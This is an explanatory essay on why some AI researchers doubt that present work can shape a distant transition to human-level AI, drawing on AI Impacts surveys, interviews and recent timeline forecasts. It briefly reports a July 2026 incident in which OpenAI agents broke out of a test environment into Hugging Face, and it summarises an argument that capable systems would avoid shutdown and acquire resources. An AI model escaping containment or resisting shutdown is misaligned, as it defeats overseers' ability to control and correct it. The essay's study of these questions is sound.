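# Reasons researchers doubt that current work can shape a distant transition to human-level AI

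## What the doubt is and what it is not

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers expect machines to match people at every kind of work one day and accept that this could end badly, but still see no point in working on the problem now. They think that if the event is many decades away, very little that anyone does today will change how it goes. Other people, many of them donors and philosophers, have concluded that working on it now is among the best uses of a career. The two camps may agree about the danger, but they disagree about how much anyone can influence an event so far in the future.

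### Terms

"Human-level AI" has no single meaning, but Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give a usable one in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which they call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The question concerns feasibility, not adoption, and excludes tasks, such as jury service, in which being human is itself the advantage. The standard is demanding, since a machine that outperforms every software engineer but cannot wire a new house would not meet it.

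The transition is the period in which human-level AI arrives and its lasting effects on society settle. Early work is research, institution-building or policy work that people do long before the transition to improve its outcome. AI safety research only partly overlaps with early work. Grace and colleagues define safety research as anything that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than to make them more capable. Their examples range from research on long-term existential risk to, in one version of the question, methods for measuring bias in AI models. Someone who measures bias in a hiring model does safety research by this definition, but may not be thinking about the transition.

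The alignment problem is how to get an advanced AI system to pursue what people want, not merely what they literally specified. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes the worry as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." His usual illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. When Grace and colleagues put Russell's argument to researchers, a majority rated the problem very important or higher, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and this combination of answers needs explaining.

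Effective altruists try to find, by evidence and argument, where money and careers do the most good. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's own website, they typically look for problems that are large, neglected by others, and tractable, meaning that extra effort leads to real progress. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) roughly defines longtermism as the view that making the distant future go better is among the most important moral tasks people face today. On this view, the right thing to do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away, so any event that could determine the course of that future is unusually important.

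### Four other doubts

People decline to work on the risks of human-level AI for many reasons, and four of them have nothing to do with influence.

Researchers may doubt that human-level AI is possible. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) traces one version of this doubt to Ada Lovelace, who wrote that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

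Researchers may think human-level AI is possible but doubt that it is dangerous. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that evolution gave humans the desire to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build such drives into machines. Members of a panel on long-term AI futures that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened in 2009 were sceptical overall of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and of any large-scale loss of control.

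A few people accept the danger but deny that it matters. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis has argued that humanity should make room for superior machines. Yampolskiy calls this position "Let the Smarter Beings Win" and says that most AI researchers do not realise anyone holds it.

A much more common view is that the harms of present AI systems should come first. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this view as the Distraction Argument, which says that talk of existential risk draws attention away from real harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate, and leads legislators to focus on hypothetical systems. They find little evidence for these causal claims. California's governor, for instance, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the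 largest models. The argument is about what deserves attention, and a person could accept it while believing that early work would be highly effective.

A computer-vision researcher in 2015 could have none of these doubts and still turn down a colleague's offer of five years of funding to leave vision and work on alignment. She could think that brains are physical systems and that engineers will match them, probably after she has retired. She could find Russell's argument convincing and believe that human extinction would be the worst possible outcome, outweighing the harms of the face-recognition systems her own field produces. She would turn down the offer because she expects the systems that matter to look nothing like the ones she works on. She also expects the people who build them to be more numerous, to know things she cannot know, and to have every reason to want their machines to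 do as intended.

A researcher with this doubt already accepts the arguments that human-level AI is dangerous, so more of them would not address it. She can even be a longtermist, since Greaves and colleagues list how far anyone can predict and control the far future among the main questions that supporters and critics of longtermism still discuss. Evidence that the transition is closer than she thinks, or that some kinds of work keep their value for decades, could change her mind.

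Real doubters rarely hold this doubt on its own, though the computer scientist Michael Littman comes fairly close. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of sceptical arguments, quotes him comparing safety mechanisms for general AI to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. He objected to proposing specific mechanisms, not to raising awareness or scoping out possibilities. But he also thought that recursive self-improvement lay far from the core direction of AI, which is partly a doubt about the danger. The well-known comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars is even more mixed. It suggests that the risk is remote, that people could manage it easily, and that nobody is seriously trying to bring it about, and only the first two concern influence.

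### A formula for the probability shift

The researcher's reasons become easier to test once they are attached to quantities. Call the change in the chance of disaster that a piece of early work brings about its probability shift. Divide the future into periods t, and then

shift = e × Σ p(t) r(t) a(t)

where the sum runs over all the periods and

- p(t) is the chance that the transition comes in period t;
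- r(t) is relevance, the chance that the work still bears on events if the transition comes then;
- a(t) is additionality, the chance that nobody else would have done the work in time, given that it is relevant;
- e is the fall in the chance of disaster if the work is both relevant and additional.

To be relevant in period t, work has to last until then, meaning that people still know the results or the institution still functions, and it has to fit the systems that people are building by then. The formula simplifies by using one value of e for every period, though the same insight might help more in a slow transition than in a rushed one. It also has no separate term for harm, so early work that backfires has to appear as a negative e.

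As an invented example, suppose the vision researcher gives the transition a 5% chance of coming within 20 years, 45% between 20 and 60 years, 40% later than that, and 10% never. She puts relevance in the three periods at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, and additionality at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying probability, relevance and additionality for each period gives 0.015, 0.009 and 0.0008, which sum to 0.0248. If a career of relevant and additional work would cut the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point (e = 0.001), the shift is about 0.000025, or one in 40,000.

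She gives a transition in the next 20 years only a 5% probability, but that period contributes three-fifths of the total because early work is most likely to be relevant and least likely to be redundant then. So believing that the transition is probably far away is not enough to justify the doubt. She would also have to say how improbable an early transition is. If she lowered her 5% to 1% and moved the difference into the middle period, the total would fall by almost half. Distance also has no effect by itself, since the shift would be the same whether the transition came in 2030 or 2130 if relevance and additionality stayed constant over time.

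The main arguments for the doubt lower different parts of the formula. The argument from distance lowers p(t) in the early periods. The argument from future knowledge lowers r(t), on the grounds that later researchers will understand the relevant systems and that work done before then will have addressed the wrong problem. The argument from tractability can lower any of three factors. If nobody can make progress yet, e is close to zero. If ordinary engineering will solve the problem anyway, a(t) is close to zero. If results and institutions decay, the lasting part of r(t) shrinks. Because the factors multiply, moderate doubts about each of them produce a very small number. The doubts also overlap, so it is easy to count one fact twice. For example, the expectation that there will be far more researchers later may be a reason to lower either relevance or additionality, but someone who uses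 it to lower both needs to explain why it supports two separate discounts.

### Where the published taxonomies put these arguments

In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Russell divides the replies he hears from technical audiences into denial, deflection and instant solutions. Deniers say the problem is not real. Deflectors accept that it is real but argue against trying to solve it, because they think it is unsolvable, less important than other things, or best not mentioned. The doubt about influence is a deflection, but for a reason Russell does not list. The vision researcher thinks the problem is solvable, important and fit for discussion, but she thinks other people should work on it later.

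Yampolskiy sorts about 35 objections into six groups: priorities, technical, AI safety, ethical, biased and miscellaneous. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy arrange a larger collection by the kind of mistake they see in it. Neither scheme has a heading for doubts about influence, so the arguments turn up in several places. (AGI, in the labels below, is artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI.)

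| Argument | What it lowers | Nearest label in Yampolskiy | Nearest section in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is too far off | p(t) in early periods | "Too Far" (priorities) | "Crux of Time Illusion" |
| Later researchers will know much more | r(t) | "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" (priorities) | "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry" |
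| No useful work is possible yet, or none will last | e, a(t), lasting part of r(t) | "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" (AI safety); "So Easy it will be Solved Automatically" (miscellaneous) | "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry" |

The fit in the middle row is loose. An objector who sees no path from present methods to AGI is usually arguing about dates, and mentions only in passing the further step that present safety work will therefore concern the wrong kind of system. Additionality is also mentioned only briefly. Yampolskiy includes the objection that many smart people are already working on safety and will take care of it, but only in a list of objections for future analysis. "AI Can't be Safe" differs from the tractability argument, despite the resemblance, because it puts e at zero for work at any date, even just before the transition.

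Both surveys try to rebut the objections they classify, but the quality of their replies varies. Yampolskiy answers "Too Far" by saying that safety mechanisms may take even longer to develop than superintelligence, and that superintelligence has a non-zero chance of arriving earlier. Those are serious points about r(t) and p(t). He answers "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" by saying that the field has produced a significant number of publications. The number of papers is no evidence for or against the vision researcher's view, because she doubted that the papers would matter in 2070, not that people could write them.

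Swoboda and colleagues take a narrower approach and examine the three arguments they consider most popular in the media, none of which is the doubt about influence. One is the Distraction Argument. Another, the Argument from Human Frailty, is that AI is dangerous only through human failings that society has reason to correct anyway. The third, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, is that humanity will pass several points where it can still stop a dangerous system, starting with the decision whether to build one. This third argument is the closest to the doubt about influence. It would become an argument that a(t) is low if one added the premise that people at those later points will manage well enough without help from earlier generations. Swoboda and colleagues reply that stopping at the checkpoint before superintelligence would require people to recognise the danger and cooperate,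 and they note that no laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a map of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, includes a blunter reply, that humanity tends to respond only to immediate crises, so waiting is too late. If that is right, additionality is high because most people reason as the vision researcher does.

### When the question was live

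The dispute over early work ran mainly from about 2009, when the AAAI panel reported, to about 2020. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the alignment problem to a wide audience in 2014, and most people on both sides of the argument then assumed that human-level AI was several decades away. Asya Bergal of AI Impacts, the organisation behind the researcher surveys, gave a talk on whether the chance of human-level AI within 20 years was below 5%. She wanted to know because a chance that low would change what altruists should do and might, for example, make broader movement-building more important. In the formula, this is a question about p(t) in the first period.

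The premise that the transition is distant is now disputed. Grace and colleagues report that the date by which surveyed researchers gave even odds of HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and *Effective altruism in depth* mentions many forecasts of a transition within a decade. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still reports that people commonly dismiss such scenarios as too improbable or too far off to worry about. But even 2047 is only about two decades away, and a researcher who is now the age the imagined one was in 2015 could expect to still be working then.

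## What surveys and interviews of AI researchers show

Many AI researchers answer surveys much as the hypothetical vision researcher who turned down five years of funding would. Most of the evidence comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 and kept most of its questions the same.

### The four surveys

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI research venues. In 2016 and 2022 it used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second round as a rerun of the first. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal. The fourth round went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts sent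 19,874 invitations in that round, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

| Round | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 (June to August) | A random half of the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 (October) | The previous year's authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
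| 2024 (December) | The previous year's authors at the same six venues | 1,580 | 10%, before exclusions |

The response rate has halved over the series, and nine out of ten researchers did not reply in the last round. In 2023 Grace and colleagues tried to keep opinions about AI risk from affecting who answered. They described the subject only vaguely in their invitations and, after payment substantially raised the response rate in a pilot, offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. They also looked for signs of response bias and found none that would change the results much. Such checks can show that different groups of researchers replied at similar rates, but they cannot reveal the opinions of those who did not reply. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety research, paid for the 2023 survey, though the team preregistered its analysis.

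Widening the sample in 2023 seems to have done little harm to comparisons with earlier rounds. Where Grace and colleagues checked, the NeurIPS and ICML authors among their respondents held very similar opinions to everyone else. However, each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions, so many of the results rest on several hundred answers rather than answers from all 2,778 respondents.

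### Important, hard, and not more valuable to work on

The alignment questions begin with a summary of Russell's argument. Respondents then say whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on the problem "today, compared to other problems in AI", and how hard it is compared with those other problems.

In 2016, 39% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. But 63% said work on it at that time was less or much less valuable than work on other AI problems, and about 8% said it was more valuable.

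At least 31% of respondents in 2016 rated the problem very important or higher but did not think work on it was worth more than other AI work. That is the share left if the 8% who thought such work was worth more all belonged to the 39% who rated the problem that highly, and a smaller overlap would make the share larger. The pattern therefore cannot come only from one group of researchers who worry and another group who do not.

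By 2023 more researchers took the problem seriously. Grace and colleagues found that 41% called it very important and another 13% put it among the most important problems in the field. Most also thought it harder than other problems in AI, with 36% calling it harder and 21% much harder. Even so, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems. The gap between importance and present value therefore remained after the release of ChatGPT and a 15-point rise in the share who thought the problem very important. Portfolio's account of the 2024 round gives no figures for these questions.

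Researchers' answers about how hard a problem is are, by themselves, weak evidence of whether they think early work on it is useful. Someone who thinks a problem is unusually hard might want to start early because it will take a long time, or might expect a year of work to achieve very little.

### Support for more safety research

Answers to a different question seem to show the opposite. AI Impacts asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it does now. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted more, and about a third wanted "much more", over twice the 2016 share. Portfolio reports that 72% wanted more or much more in the 2024 round.

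This does not contradict the alignment answers, because the baseline was present effort in one question and the rest of AI in the other. A researcher could want society to triple its spending on safety, from a low level, and still think the average problem in her field deserves more of her colleagues' time than alignment does.

The 70% is also weak evidence that researchers believe early work is useful, because the survey defines safety research broadly. Besides long-term existential risk, the question's examples include making models easier to interpret, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. Adding bias measurement to the list did not detectably change the answers.

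### Estimates of extinction

Researchers who think the danger is close to zero would have little reason to work on it now, even if they thought current work could shape the transition. AI Impacts has asked researchers about the danger in several ways. In the general version, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, and Portfolio gives a median of 10% for the 2024 round.

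The median doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next. The spread of answers matters more than the median or the mean. When AI Impacts pooled the three versions of the extinction question that it used in 2024, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

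The exact numbers may be unreliable because answers depend on how the question is asked. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked one random group about extinction or disempowerment from any AI advances, and another about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI systems. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Yet the second group gave higher answers, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. With 1,321 people in one group and 661 in the other, the gap of three percentage points between the means is probably not due to chance. Mentioning loss of control seems to have made respondents picture a particular scenario and judge the outcome more likely. Grace and colleagues also cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on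 how the question was asked. The estimates fell sharply when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples.

The trend also depends on the question. In another item, respondents assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean share for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while answers to the direct extinction questions hardly changed.

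There is some evidence that researchers become more worried about AI the more they think about it. In 2023, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues point out that the worry may have come first and caused the thinking. One of their tables shows a much bigger difference, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Those figures are hard to believe, because they imply that well over half of the two groups combined gave such an answer, whereas the same paper reports that only 38% of all participants gave even 10% or more.

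Most respondents put the risk well above zero, though the right numbers are uncertain. Yet in 2023, 55% said that public concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, either almost entirely or to a large extent. Researchers also disagreed about how to respond to the danger. When asked in 2024 which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

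### What the answers leave open

Of the AI Impacts survey questions, the one about value comes closest to measuring doubt that current work can influence a distant transition, but it has three weaknesses as a measure.

The survey question compares problems within AI. An altruist choosing a career might compare alignment with malaria or pandemic preparedness, and could conclude that alignment is more valuable than either while agreeing that some other problem in AI is more valuable still. The question also doesn't define "valuable", so respondents may have had different things in mind, such as lives saved, scientific interest or the chance of a good paper.

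Respondents also gave a rating without a reason, so a low rating could reflect any of the arguments that lower a factor in the formula, or none of them. Someone who thinks alignment research is useless until engineers have built something close to human-level AI would give the same rating as someone who thinks it is useful but already has enough people. The first doubt is about tractability and the second is about additionality. Another result from 2023 narrows the possible reasons slightly. Only 20% of respondents gave better than even odds that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices. So most did not expect ordinary progress to solve this part of the problem within five years, though they may have expected it to do so later.

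The last weakness is the sample. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 round probably under-represents researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where it finds people to survey. In 2023, respondents in industry and academia gave the same median extinction risk, 5%, which suggests that the bias may be small for that question. But industry includes many people who build recommendation systems and have never worked at a frontier laboratory. The newest answers also predate the events of 2026, including the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the company Hugging Face.

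In a more recent but far smaller poll from October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had contributed to AI papers, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. Almost four in ten wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. With 103 respondents, a result of 30% has a margin of error of around nine percentage points even if the sample was random. The poll still suggests that a good part of the field now finds a near-term danger plausible, so the older answers about work "today" are a poor guide to what researchers would answer now.

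### The reasons researchers give

Open questions and interviews reveal more about researchers' reasons, though they reach fewer people or record less about each. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open question. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 46% said that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Portfolio notes that the two results are compatible. Researchers may endorse a concern from a list even if it isn't the main one they name unprompted.

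Even when listed as a concern, loss of control ranked well below other worries. Of the respondents, 83% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, and 77% about the manipulation of public opinion. This ranking fits the common view that present harms should come first.

In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and took them through two arguments. The first was the alignment problem, and the second was that a capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. The interviewees were divided on both. Some of those who rejected the alignment argument said that researchers would solve such problems in the normal course of developing AI, or that testing would expose them before anyone released a dangerous system. Both objections concern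 additionality in the formula.

Gates also asked some of them whether they would consider working on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, and nearly all of those said they would first need more knowledge, a specific research question, or some incentive. The others tended to say that it was not their problem, given their existing research and skills, or that they would want to see examples of the danger in current systems. Some thought it was the wrong moment in their careers. The proportion interested was probably lower among all the interviewees, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had already dismissed the arguments.

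These answers are less clear-cut than the imagined vision researcher's doubt, which is about the year 2070. A real interviewee who says that alignment does not match his skills may have no view about 2070, and his answer would be just as reasonable if the transition were five years away. The request for a concrete research question is closer to a doubt about influence, since it suggests that the interviewee could not see how effort would turn into progress. A good research agenda could remove that doubt.

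In the years up to 2015, GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, looked for people who could make a sophisticated case against preparing for the risks of advanced AI, as distinct from a case that the risks will not materialise. It contacted senior computer scientists and attended a conference on the subject. It evidently found no case strong enough to deter it, since its Open Philanthropy project began funding work on AI risk in 2015. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the doubt was then more of an intuition than a worked-out position. Researchers who think a subject is not worth their time have little reason to write a careful paper explaining why, and they will probably not work out a careful argument for a funder who phones them.

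Researchers whom the surveys mostly miss have recently begun to give interviews too. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes a video series in which the non-profit Palisade Research interviews twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at the first two, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at ten per cent or more, and says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk.

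Nanda's remark is the opposite of the vision researcher's position, but it is weak evidence against her. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented, so people who think safety work is pointless were unlikely to be interviewed. Nanda also works at a company that builds the systems in question, so he can judge that his research matters while assuming little about which methods will still be in use decades later. The vision researcher found it impossible to make such an assumption in 2015.

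## The argument that human-level AI is too far off

The imagined vision researcher's simplest reason to turn down five years of alignment funding in 2015 is her belief that the transition to human-level AI is many decades away. She must also assume that work on something that distant should wait, because many worthwhile projects, such as planting oaks, take decades to produce benefits.

### Early statements

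Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Stanford and Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the argument in 2015. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that overpopulation might become a pressing problem there in hundreds of years, if people colonised the planet, but that effort spent on it today would be wasted. Evil AI might arrive in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, and "I don't know how to productively work on that."

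Ng had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was far off. English-Chinese translation systems had by then processed far more parallel text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human learning must work very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His observation was sound, but it didn't fully support his conclusion, because later systems translated far better while still needing far more text than a person does. The large difference in how machines learn had not kept their performance low.

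Human-level AI may also arrive without the clear warning that would precede overpopulation on Mars. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum thread about the interview (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), pointed out that several other events have to happen before anyone could usefully work on Martian overpopulation. People would have to land, build settlements and raise several generations of children. These events would be impossible to miss, and censuses would show the population growing decades before it became too large.

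According to another commenter's summary of a video in the thread, Yann LeCun said that human-level AI was not near, agreed that important issues would arise when it became near, and thought people should talk about them but not yet act. This summary comes closer than Ng's remarks to an argument based on timing alone, because it more clearly separates when human-level AI will arrive from whether it will be dangerous.

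The AAAI panel of 2009 is an earlier but less exact example, because its members were sceptical about whether an intelligence explosion and loss of control would happen, not about when. Eric Horvitz, then the association's president, commissioned the panel, which met at Asilomar in California. People often cite it as evidence that experts were unworried, but its members did not recommend postponing all work. They favoured more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems.

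Ng has since changed his argument. In his letter *Existential Risk?* (2023), he responded to a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, listed harms he did take seriously, such as bias and job displacement, and said he would talk to people who might explain the danger to him. The letter does not argue that human-level AI is far off, and his doubt about the danger itself does not depend on that claim.

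### What the surveys say about the date

The AI Impacts surveys are the longest-running record of when AI researchers expect human-level AI. They include separate questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the full automation of labour. The table gives the years by which the pooled answers imply a 50% chance of each.

| Round | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
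| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures for the last round come from Portfolio, and the automation date for 2016 comes from *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), which puts it 120 years away. Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop come from the passing of time, and the other 19 from earlier forecasts. Most of the shift in forecasts came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, when Grace and colleagues found that the HLMI date had moved 13 years earlier and the automation date 48 years earlier.

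Forecasts from before 2016 do not fit a pattern of human-level AI getting steadily closer. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups around 2012, including the most-cited researchers in the field and people who attended conferences on general AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a recent posting of their paper, gives 2040 as the overall median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI, about two decades sooner than the date researchers gave in 2016. The difference may come partly from the samples and partly from the definition, since Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. But anyone who had read only those two results in 2016 could have concluded that human-level AI was getting further away.

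The gap between the two columns is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to rely on either date. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, which is if anything the harder standard. *Forecasting Transformative AI* notes that the 2016 questions were worded to be logically equivalent, but AI Impacts says the two questions have always produced very different answers.

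AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines full automation as the point when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, explains the later date for full automation by saying that it requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's definition does not require deployment. Some respondents may have thought about deployment anyway. Others may have pictured benchmarks when asked about tasks, and surgeons and judges when asked about occupations. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts says the reason for the gap is unclear and that differences in definition and wording may contribute to it.

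Whatever the cause, rewording the question moved the 2024 date by 56 years, about three times as far as eight years of AI progress moved the HLMI date. Anyone who cites 2042 to show that the transition is near, or 2098 to show that it is remote, has chosen the question that suits their argument. The direction of change since 2022 is more trustworthy than any of the dates, because it is the same for both questions.

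Pooling the forecasts adds further uncertainty. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a continuous curve to each person's three points and combines the curves into one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps require judgement calls. These choices matter most when respondents disagree a lot. If one person gives even odds by 2035 and another by 2150, the year at which their combined curve reaches 50% depends heavily on the shape the analyst assumed for each person's curve between and beyond their three points.

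The first premise of the argument requires enough confidence in a late date to set the early decades aside. Survey answers that shift by half a century with the wording of the question cannot justify that confidence. Such unreliable surveys cannot prove that the transition is near either, and a person who trusted both questions equally might average the answers and settle on about 2070. But a late best guess is not enough to support the premise.

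### Forecasts in late 2026

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* paraphrases Helen Toner's observation that "long timelines" now means a much shorter wait than it once did. Before ChatGPT, people with long timelines saw no sign that human-level AI would come in the next 30 years and thought it premature to work on controlling it. Many people now said to have long timelines expect it in 10 or 20 years. Forecasts in late 2026 still vary widely, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

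According to Portfolio, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories do. The experts think generative AI could assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. Both estimates leave most working hours unassisted, though they concern the use of AI rather than the arrival of human-level AI.

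By the end of a period charted in *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, forecasters on the public prediction site Metaculus expected AGI in only about five years, on average. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that the central estimates from prediction markets, and from models that extrapolate from computing power, fall in the 2030s. Ord's own median is 2038, for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. He also cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

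The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, which revised its forecasts in both directions within a year. At the start of 2026 the group pushed its dates back to the early 2030s for AI that codes autonomously and to 2034 for superintelligence, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, which cites the *Guardian*. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

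A much larger revision followed on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, though even that would fall short of HLMI, which includes physical tasks.

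The biggest of many factors in the revision was a report from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, their most aggressive. They then extrapolated several trends. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, reached the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027, while a projection from employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work reached it in mid-2028. In the runs of their main model that matched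 the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027.

These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because several start from the same estimate or from other figures about Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check that estimate properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. The doubling also refers to scores on well-specified tests. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn their main conclusions. According to Mother Jones, even people who work on extreme AI risks mostly expect them in a few years, not a few months.

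Some researchers still think present methods will never reach human-level AI. LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to it, the French magazine Alliancy reports in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). His long-standing reason is that systems trained mainly to predict text lack a good model of the physical world and cannot plan by predicting the effects of their actions. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction, has long argued that neural networks fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data.

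Other researchers doubt that the transition will be fast more than they doubt that current methods can lead to human-level AI. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told the *Guardian* in early 2026 that many people had lengthened their timelines over the previous year because AI's performance was so uneven, and that enormous inertia in the real world would delay full social change. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, and rejects the view of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. Electricity took decades to spread through industry, which is a good reason to expect society to change slowly after the technology exists. The comparison is weaker if AI companies use the technology in their own research, where they face no customers and few regulators.

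A researcher can agree with Ng that human-level AI needs new ideas and still expect someone to have them soon. In the small Cybernews poll of October 2026, according to Playtech, 52.4% of the 103 researchers said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% said current methods were enough. Yet 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and another 19.4% within three to five. Those three groups total 66%, so at least 18% of respondents must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. The poll's definition of AGI was looser than AI Impacts' definition of HLMI.

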